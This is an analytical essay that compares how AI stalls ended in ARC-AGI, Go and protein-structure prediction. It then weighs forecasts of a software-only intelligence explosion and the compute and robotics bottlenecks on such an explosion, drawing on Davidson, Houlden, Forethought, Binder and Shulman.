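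Memory greatly affects scores in these games. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on the other. OpenAI had already found in July that the same two features tripled Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is therefore the fair measure of progress on a fixed test, though some of it may come from models getting better at taking notes.

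ARC-AGI-1 is the only one of the three sets on which AI stalled for years. The other two show how fast AI can now go from almost nothing to a high score on a new test, but they aren't evidence about how years-long stalls end.

### Go

A Go program existed by 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and better than everyone in 2017. They were weak for much of that time. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* describes three games from the end of 1997, in which Taiwanese trainee professionals played Handtalk, then the leading program. They gave it an 11-stone handicap, and one of the trainees still won.

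Chess programs improved whenever processors got faster, because the extra speed let them look further ahead. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs.

In 2006 Go programmers introduced a form of Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many quick games from a position and gives more time to the moves that turn out well. These programs could use extra computing power and reached strong amateur level. Late in 2014 programmers began to add deep neural networks.

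AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, combined tree search, deep networks and self-play. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, which let the search ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position. They then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Finally, they trained a "value network" to predict the winner, using one position from each of 30 million self-play games, so the search didn't have to play every line to the end.

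At each step of its search, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as N grows. AlphaGo therefore starts with moves a strong player might consider, then relies more and more on how they turned out.

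AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. By October 2017 DeepMind had a version that learned only from self-play and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) disputes how sudden the win was. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey behind the ten-year figure, and a game-AI expert he had asked a year earlier had estimated five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Brundage counts this prediction as one year off, though by Grace's date it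 was two years off.

Much of the jump also came from spending more. On one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. Its largest version used 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors, and DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, while rival programs typically had one or two. Facebook's Go program had also gained two or three amateur grades in a few months by using deep networks. AlphaGo shows how fast a well-funded team can finish a problem once the main ideas exist, but it is a weak example of an unforeseeable jump because a line through the earlier data came within two years of the actual date.

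### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods for predicting protein shapes every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers collect proteins whose structures nobody has published, and assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing which team made them.

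The main score, GDT-TS, depends on how close the predicted atoms are to their real positions. After laying the predicted structure over the real one, assessors calculate

(P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of the chain's main carbon atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would score 60. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a laboratory model.

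Scores for protein structure prediction changed little from the fifth contest in 2002 to the twelfth in 2016. In 2018 the best scores for the hardest proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind's AlphaFold came first that year, but it had the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all proteins. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest, where the next-best predictions scored below 60.

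Researchers had been developing the ideas behind this while the scores were flat. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across related species, they probably touch. For years researchers couldn't separate real contacts from indirect correlations, but better statistical methods made this possible from about 2010. In 2017 deep networks began to turn the correlations into distances between atoms. AlphaFold predicted the distances first and then searched for a shape to fit them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 as a single network from sequence to finished structure, so every part learned to improve the final shape.

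One assessor thought the 2020 results were so good that the team must either be close to solving the problem or be cheating. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, checked using laboratory data on a receptor protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost ten years. With AlphaFold2's prediction, they solved it easily.

### What the three have in common

In all three fields, a failed attempt uses only computing time. Grading is exact, because an ARC answer must match the correct grid, a Go game has a winner, and the GDT-TS score compares a predicted protein structure with a measured one. A better method also runs on existing chips, whereas a company with a better driving system still has to add cars and cities, which has taken Waymo years.

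These conditions explain why progress was fast once somebody had the right method, but not when that happened, because they also held during the slow years. Go had an exact score in 1968, and CASP had one throughout its 14-year standstill, so a stall can last for years even when testing is easy.

Protein prediction also depended on a great deal of physical work. AlphaFold2 learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Lupas and colleagues estimated that this work cost many billions of dollars. DeepMind didn't have to wait for those experiments because other people had already done them.

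In 2022 CASP added RNA, for which laboratories have measured far fewer structures than for proteins, in the hope that the methods behind AlphaFold would work there too. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report no apparent improvement by 2024. Almost all the predictions were poor unless a team had a similar known structure to copy, and deep learning did no better than older methods. They think the main reason is the shortage of measured structures. RNA predictions are as easy to attempt as protein predictions and are graded just as exactly.

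Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved greatly between 2020 and 2022, when teams applied AlphaFold's methods to the problem. A breakthrough can therefore lead quickly to progress on a related problem, but only if that problem has enough data.

### How often progress jumps

Three famous breakthroughs chosen after the fact can't show that stalls usually end abruptly. A fair test would start with every domain that had stalled in, say, 2010 and follow each one. Those domains would include Go and protein structure, but also household robots and driving, whose stall ended gradually.

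The research group AI Impacts has come closest to a systematic count of such cases, though it looked for jumps in technology generally, not just for the ends of stalls. It studied 37 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress (Grace 2020). Ten jumps equalled more than a century of earlier progress, and five equalled between ten and a hundred years.

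These numbers overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts (2019) says it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and was deliberately looking for discontinuous ones, so the sample is "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* independently checked 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. If a third of those survived closer study, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which the author suspects is still too high. That rate covers each technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump in a particular year is much smaller.

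However, neither count is limited to fields that have stalled. A stall makes a large jump more likely on this measure, because when the earlier trend is almost flat, even a modest improvement equals many years of progress at the earlier rate.

How sudden o3's jump looks also depends on whether you compare it with earlier contest entries or earlier language models. The best ARC contest score rose from 20% to 33% in about four years, or 3.25 points a year. At that rate, o3's move from the contest record of 55.5% to 75.7% equalled about six years of progress, which is too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Language models answering directly had gained only 1.25 points a year. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had scored 18%, and o3's gain over it equalled about 46 years of progress at that slower rate. Both calculations are crude, since a percentage can't keep rising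 in a straight line and the scores come from two slightly different sets of secret puzzles.

AI Impacts also studied how long AI takes to cross the range of human ability. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates about 49 years from beginner to superhuman. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for draughts and about 20 for StarCraft, a video game in which AI had reached a high professional level. Recognising objects in ImageNet photographs took only 3 years, but that was from untrained to trained human level.

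A long climb from novice to champion level can still end quickly. Go's took 30 years, including six in which faster processors hardly helped and the two and a half from the first deep networks to the win over Ke Jie. How sudden the progress looks depends on the starting point. It looks like a jump when measured from AlphaGo, but like a slow climb that sped up at the end when measured from the first program to beat a novice.

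### When a solved test isn't a solved skill

A high score can also make AI seem to have learned more than it has. The released o3 scored 53.0% on ARC's first set but 3.0% on the second, which has the same format and which people can also solve. So o3 had learned much less than a general ability to work out new rules. Later models did well on the second set but scored under 1% on the third.

ARC's designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, so AI will start near zero on each new set for as long as such puzzles exist. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to make them. By that standard, AI was still short of AGI in March 2026. But AI is closing the gap with people faster. It took about five years to get close to human scores on the first set and less than one to reach 84.6% on the second. The scores alone don't show whether AI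 is getting better at handling novelty in general or companies are getting better at preparing it for this kind of test.

Go doesn't have this problem, because winning games is the whole skill. Protein structure prediction has it in part. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no protein in the 2024 contest whose overall fold every team got wrong, and it calls the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved". But proteins also move, change shape and bind to other molecules, and predictions of alternative shapes remain poor. Lupas and colleagues described AlphaFold2 as the first step on a new path rather than the last step towards solving protein folding.

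ARC Prize had expected AI to go on needing more moves than people to learn a new game, but with the OpenAI features switched on, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, where nobody can grade an attempt by checking it against a finished grid.

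## The software-only explosion and whether it avoids physical work

A failed experiment in AI research, like a lost game of Go, usually wastes only computing time. The case for a software-only explosion builds on this. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that once AI can do all of AI research, better software alone could make progress faster and faster on existing chips.

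The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model today could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years the chips used for training could run millions. If each copy were as good as a top human researcher, an AI company would suddenly have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But the first systems may be much less efficient. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

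Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and they guess that this many extra researchers might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. That would be a large one-off jump in speed, but progress might not keep accelerating afterward, because improvements also get harder to find.

### Deriving the condition

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two forces with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress slows with each doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If that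 pattern continues, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The times for all the doublings add up to eight months, at which point the model predicts infinite progress. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before then.

The general condition uses r, the returns to software research. Let I be all the research done so far and S the level of software, with

S = I^r

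To double S, researchers have to multiply I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to S, so twice as much gets done each month after a doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This is less than 1 only if r is greater than 1.

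| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for seven doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.5 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.1 months |

Seven doublings make software 128 times better. At r = 0.8, progress slows with each doubling, but software still reaches that level in about a year. Even a slowing feedback loop could therefore meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires only that years of progress fit into months.

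### How researchers have estimated r

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all AI research, but r can be estimated from the past by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For computer vision, Epoch AI's median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch AI's central estimates for computer chess (0.8), how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data (1.6), linear programming (1.1) and programs that solve logic problems (3.5). They think r for AI software is currently about 1 to 4, and about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing.

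*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the figure for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and added tools improve a finished model | 4 |
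| A fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy gains at new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up some of the easy gains by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. In the first adjustment, for example, Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of software. They based this on estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 with everything else unchanged lowers the final estimate to about 1.0, the dividing line between an explosion and a fizzle.

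Davidson and Houlden deal with this by using a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. About 60% of their probability lies above 1, which is why they give a 60% chance that progress will accelerate, at least for a while, after the initial jump. The range is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the data don't show that an explosion is more likely than not.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the company's computing power constant and draw four numbers at random from these ranges:

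| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to adding researchers in parallel, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%. If the period is four months instead, their estimates fall to about 40% and 10%.

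The estimate of the initial speed-up is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Their overall estimates imply that software progress would be about 10 times faster, but their separate estimates for each source of speed gave a total of 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because earlier, weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is even more of a guess. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations in 30 years of learning, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10^28. If so, AI training could become about ten thousand times more efficient before it matched human learning. They expect a good deal of further improvement to be possible, because people spend little of their lives studying any one subject and evolution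 was limited to slow parts for the brain.

The parameter p makes progress accelerate much more slowly than in the simple derivation, which assumes p = 1. Doubling the number of parallel researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, and p is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and because progress also depends on experiments. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last if p = 0.3, compared with 89% if p = 1. With p = 0.3, progress becomes twice as fast only after 20 doublings, which is a millionfold improvement.

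In the median case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so software that improves eight times faster produces four years of progress a year even though computing power isn't growing. If that pace held steady, three years of progress would take nine months. The runaway acceleration that follows matters more for the extreme outcomes. At the median values it doesn't last long, because the model lowers r as software approaches its limits, and r falls below 1 after seven or eight doublings.

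This makes the forecast depend heavily on full automation. If AI can't automate some part of research for another ten years, the initial jump comes later or in small steps. Davidson and Houlden simulated a gradual build-up to full automation and got similar overall results, but they assumed that full automation arrives.

### The compute bottleneck

A software-only explosion doesn't need robots, but it still depends on computer chips, because AI researchers have to test their ideas and the number of chips limits how many experiments they can run. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher gets a thousandth of the computing power.

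A common way to model this is to write research input as

L^α × C^(1−α)

where L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power for experiments and α is the importance of labour. If C is fixed, doubling L multiplies research input by only 2^α. The returns that matter for a software-only explosion are therefore α × r, where r now measures the returns to labour and computing together.

Figures for OpenAI show how much difference this can make. In the years after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, a guess based on how the company divides its research budget, r is about 0.96. With a fixed stock of chips, only the third that comes from labour can grow, so the effective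 returns fall to about 0.32 and the loop quickly peters out. Cutting the computer-vision estimate by the same two-thirds would reduce it from 1.4 to less than 0.5.

Davidson replies in part that such figures, which measure training efficiency, leave out much of what software research achieves. They exclude improvements to finished models and the extra value of a more capable model over a cheaper one. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by about 2.9 to account for both. That adjustment would raise the effective returns in the OpenAI figures from 0.32 to about 0.92. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how to value better capabilities, and even Davidson's generous valuation gives a result slightly below 1.

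He also thinks researchers can get by with less computing than the two-thirds figure implies. AI researchers surveyed for *AI 2027* expected to progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. If computing made up two-thirds of research input, the same cut would reduce that input by nearly 80%. The comparison is imperfect, because progress may not fall in proportion to input and the researchers were guessing, but it suggests that budget shares may overstate the computing bottleneck.

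Eth and Davidson describe several ways to save computing power. Better algorithms reduce the amount each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also learn more from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

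The last method is less convincing for techniques that work only at large scale. Researchers may have found so many improvements in recent years partly because each new generation of chips let them work at a scale nobody had explored. In a software-only explosion, new chips would no longer provide that larger scale. In a 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought concedes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r and "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already includes a cut of nearly that size, from 3 to 1.7, so halving it again would partly count the same problem twice.

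A more serious possibility is that labour and experiments are strong complements, meaning that neither is much use without more of the other. The formula above assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, research speed eventually depends on the number of chips alone, and the loop stops accelerating however high r is. This is hard to settle from past data, because AI companies have never had a vast supply of researchers and a fixed supply of chips.

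Training time is less of an obstacle than it looks. Eth and Davidson point out that if software becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can use part of the gain to finish training in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective computing power. Training runs could then keep getting shorter as progress speeds up. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model that includes this trade-off and got much the same results.

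### Lambert's and Newman's doubts

Nathan Lambert expects AI to progress in new domains as slowly as it has in robotics. Separately, he argues in Interconnects that recent progress is too closely tied to growth in computing power to become a self-sustaining loop. He also doubts that companies will give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of scarce chips, because the companies need most of those chips for improvements they already know will work.

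Lambert says that if AI research fed back on itself, companies would put research ahead of serving customers, but he expects serving customers to take a growing share of their chips. He mentions that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on only 16,000 of its 400,000 graphics chips. This is weak evidence against such a feedback loop, because training one family of models is only part of a company's research, and revenue from customers pays for more chips. Companies also have a motive to shift chips to research if the loop gets stronger. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes the chief executive of Anthropic as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help build smarter AI.

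Steve Newman, who contrasted AlphaZero with Waymo's cars, thinks an accelerating loop is possible but far from inevitable. He worries about the period when AI does most of the research but not all of it. The remaining work may be the most sophisticated part, which only senior researchers can do, so the people whose tasks AI has taken over can't simply move to it. Senior researchers might also gradually lose their judgement if they stop doing any of the detailed work. His other main concern is training data, which he expects to become less useful as AI approaches human ability, since people wrote most of it.

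Newman's first point is Amdahl's law again, with people's judgement as the slow part. It affects the years before full automation, and so when the initial jump happens. His point about data would still apply afterwards.

### Forethought's three phases

The 2026 article from Forethought takes up the objection about data. It divides future progress into three phases:

1. **Scaling.** AI companies continue much as they do now until AI matches people at AI research.
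2. **Software explosion.** AI gets rapidly better at AI research inside data centres, while its abilities at many other jobs may grow much more slowly.
3. **Broad deployment.** AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about each of them.

Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase. There is plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste, meaning good judgement about which ideas to pursue. Skills that models learn through reinforcement learning still don't transfer very well to new kinds of task. If that continues, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

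Forethought expects two slowdowns in the second phase. One is a "paradigm tax", which arises because today's models learned current methods from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists for it, and a few AI-written papers won't be enough because AI still needs many more examples than a person does. AI could therefore match people at today's research and fall behind them again after changing the field. The other slowdown comes when training data has to be better than anything people can produce, because companies can then no longer get it by paying experts to demonstrate their skills.

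Forethought expects both problems to slow the explosion without stopping its acceleration. Suppose AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes a month and a half, which is still much shorter. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

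The arithmetic is right if the handicap stays about the same. If each new method is less like anything in the human data than the last, and so harder to teach, the handicap grows and r falls. Forethought answers that AI companies can address the handicap once, by developing methods that learn from fewer examples. They have a strong incentive to do so, and people show that such learning is possible, but Forethought is unsure how much more efficiently language models now learn from their training data than they used to.

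Only the third phase needs data from the physical world. Forethought expects the learning methods AI invents in the second phase to work in the third phase too. It guesses that, where companies compete, AI will learn to do most jobs within a year after the explosion.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Feedback can begin when a company has automated only part of its research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the feedback has to be for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power.

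Their basic model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms make it easier or harder to find new ones. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds more algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the cause grows by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

(effect of algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of algorithms on AI capabilities) × (effect of AI capabilities on new discoveries) > 1

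Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.5%, and 1% higher capabilities raise the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The second loop then contributes 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8), so the first would have to supply more than 0.6 to bring the total above 1. Because the model multiplies the links, one weak link weakens the whole loop. A shortage of experiments, data or human judgement can weaken a link at any time, so acceleration may start and then die out.

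Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the acceleration of AI research can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index makes that research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since companies launched coding agents. Over ten points, 9% a point makes research 2.4 times as productive, whereas 15% would make it four times as productive. So AI is speeding up research, but not by enough to reach the threshold. The effect has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

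I put little weight on the exact gap. Two of the economists, in a July note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% could also be too high as a guide to the future. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and list Karpathy and Lambert among those who think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, the productivity gains may shrink as the easy improvements run out, unless better agents can make the harder ones.

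Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other valuable work. Lambert gives a reason to expect some of this. He says AI companies pay for training data that looks practically identical to popular benchmarks. A narrow explosion could happen while robots and driverless cars improved at their usual pace.

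### What a stall in driving or robotics implies

If AI can do all of AI research and r stays above 1 on a fixed stock of chips, the software loop can accelerate no matter how slowly robots improve. But slow progress in robotics can still be evidence about the loop, depending on its cause. If the main problems are fragile hands, expensive breakages and the need to react instantly, slow progress in robotics is little evidence about research done on a computer. If the main problem is that AI learns poorly from a small number of examples, it affects AI research too, because research taste is also hard to learn from existing data. That would be a reason to expect a longer first phase and a higher paradigm tax. We can't tell which cause is responsible from the length of the stall alone, so 20 years of slow progress in driving isn't enough to draw conclusions about r.

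Robotics matters more directly if the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. At r = 0.8, each doubling of software takes 19% longer than the last unless the company adds chips. For a while, people can build the extra chip factories, as they do now, and the added computing may keep progress fast. But if acceleration depends on adding chips faster and faster, the number of people available to build and run those factories eventually becomes the limit, and only robots that can do their work would remove it.

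## Robots as a limit on making chips and building factories

If better software can't sustain an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, the explosion will need better chips, from the chip-technology loop, or more chips, from the chip-production loop. Both loops involve physical work, but robots would speed up only some of it.

### From a chip design to a running data centre

Designing a chip is computer work, so AI could do it without robots. An existing fab (a chip factory) then makes the test chips, using machines that build up circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. Overhead rails already carry wafers between machines in a modern fab, and people mostly maintain and repair the equipment. A wafer of advanced chips takes roughly three months to go through hundreds of steps. A robot technician might fix a broken machine sooner, but it couldn't make the layers form any faster.

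Davidson and colleagues say that fabs can start printing a new design within weeks, but they estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. They base that estimate on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every 12 months. A company could sooner have enough new chips for one large training run if it gave that run a larger share of them.

Changing how fabs make chips takes longer, because engineers have to test each change on real wafers. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over this research later than software research. Experienced engineers outside AI companies pass on much of the knowledge in person, so those companies have little of it to train on.

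A large increase in the number of chips requires new fabs, and that is where skilled hands matter most.

| Step | Who or what does the work now | What better robots would change |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Engineers at computers | Nothing |
| Making test chips | Machines in an existing fab | Very little |
| Building chipmaking machines | Skilled people who assemble and align precise parts | A lot, if robots match the best assemblers |
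| Building the fab | Construction crews, pipefitters and electricians | A good deal, apart from curing and testing |
| Running the fab | Mostly machines, with people doing repairs | A little |
| Supplying electricity | Crews who build power stations and lines | Some construction time, but not the wait for permits |

Robot crews could work through the night, but concrete would still need about four weeks to reach its design strength.

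Davidson and colleagues think the physical loops are likely to accelerate once AI and robots can do all of this work. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict, they estimate about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop could sustain acceleration by itself, and about an 80% chance that the chip-production loop could. In the past, doubling all the inputs to chip research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, though extra thinking alone would produce fewer. For chip production, they argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that output more than doubles if the design also improves.

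A robot factory can repeat the same work, whereas software researchers have to find something new each time. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. But even a strong self-improvement loop will accelerate slowly if each round of construction takes years.

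### Human hands before robots

The chip-production loop is one part of an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows faster and faster once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Davidson and MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots and factories make more of themselves without human labor, and eventually machines build things with atomic precision.

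Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, described the first phase on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. An untrained worker wears a smartphone on a headset while an AI watches through the camera and explains each movement. Shulman argues that even factory workers spend most of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If hand movements make up about 10% of all work, moving everyone into manual tasks would provide roughly ten times as many hands. He also thinks AI coaching could make workers in poor countries five to ten times more productive, though he calls this estimate naive because it ignores the time needed to build the workers' tools.

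Coaching by an AI should work best for tasks where the hard part is knowing what to do, such as which valve to close. It should help less with welding a high-purity gas pipe, which a newcomer can't learn just by listening.

Still, a shortage of knowledge does hold back chipmaking. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman says that expanding a skilled workforce is one of the biggest obstacles to rapid growth at firms like TSMC and ASML. Recruits have to move and learn the job, and laying them off is painful if demand falls. An AI with a top engineer's knowledge would remove much of that delay without new robots.

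Shulman bases his estimate of possible robot production on the car industry, which made over 60 million cars a year when he spoke, while robot makers produced only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots. He calculates that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots a year. The numbers match if a car weighs about 1.5 tonnes and a robot about 90 kilograms. But a robot also needs hands, which Shulman says are expensive and which manufacturers make only in very small numbers. The conversion of American industry in the Second World War, which he cites as a precedent, took several years.

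### The work that robots can't do

Suppose a factory employs 100 people and can't hire more, and robots can take over 80% of the labour. The equivalent of 20 people were already doing the work that robots can't do. If the other 80 join them, five times as many people are doing that work, so output can rise at most fivefold, however many robots the factory adds. This is Amdahl's law again, with a ceiling of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

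Even the fivefold increase depends on retraining. If the remaining work is aligning the optics in a lithography machine and only the original 20 people can do it, the robots don't raise maximum output at all. AI coaching could let the other 80 help.

The essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to play down bottlenecks. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. In an economy that doubles every year, they would have a little over four years. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, the engineers would have two years and four months.

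Companies can also raise the ceiling by redesigning the work. Binder points out that production requires dexterity today because people designed every process around human hands. Engineers can bolt a drill to a robot arm so that the arm doesn't have to grip it, and a driverless truck doesn't need a humanoid robot at the wheel. If redesign halves the 20% of the work that robots can't do, the ceiling rises from fivefold to tenfold. If AI coaching also makes each person twice as fast at the remaining work, it rises to twentyfold.

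### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Binder estimates the speed of an industrial explosion from US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. A steel mill needs ore, power and machinery, and a machinery maker needs steel. He calculates the fastest rate, g, at which a fully automated economy could expand if it put all its output into growth and used no new technology. The doubling time is

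ln 2 / g

His series of posts, starting with *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, calculates that g would be 0.56 a year, a doubling every 15 months, if robots cost $30,000 each and factories kept today's hours. Running equipment nearly around the clock would raise g to 0.79 and shorten the doubling time to 11 months. At today's hours, completely free labour would shorten the doubling time by only about a month, because growth depends mainly on how fast industry can make machinery and buildings.

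Whether robots can do the work matters much more than their price, though price still matters somewhat. Binder says in the essay that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in the series the same rise lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years.

Today's economy couldn't start at that pace because it makes too little machinery and metal. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the transition while keeping people's consumption at its current level. Binder uses energy production to track the size of the economy, since everything needs energy. In the model, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again, assuming that factories run nearly nonstop, half of output goes into investment, and new capital takes half a year to become useful.

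Construction delays are a large part of this limit. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews could cut construction time to three to six months. Chip factories are harder to build than car factories, so this estimate may be too optimistic for them.

In Binder's model, the number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year. Shulman expects much faster growth, with robots doing more physical work than all humans within a year and their number then doubling every few months. He accepts that building a whole factory for one year's growth raises capital costs about tenfold, but expects larger production runs, cheap AI labour and better designs to make up for it.

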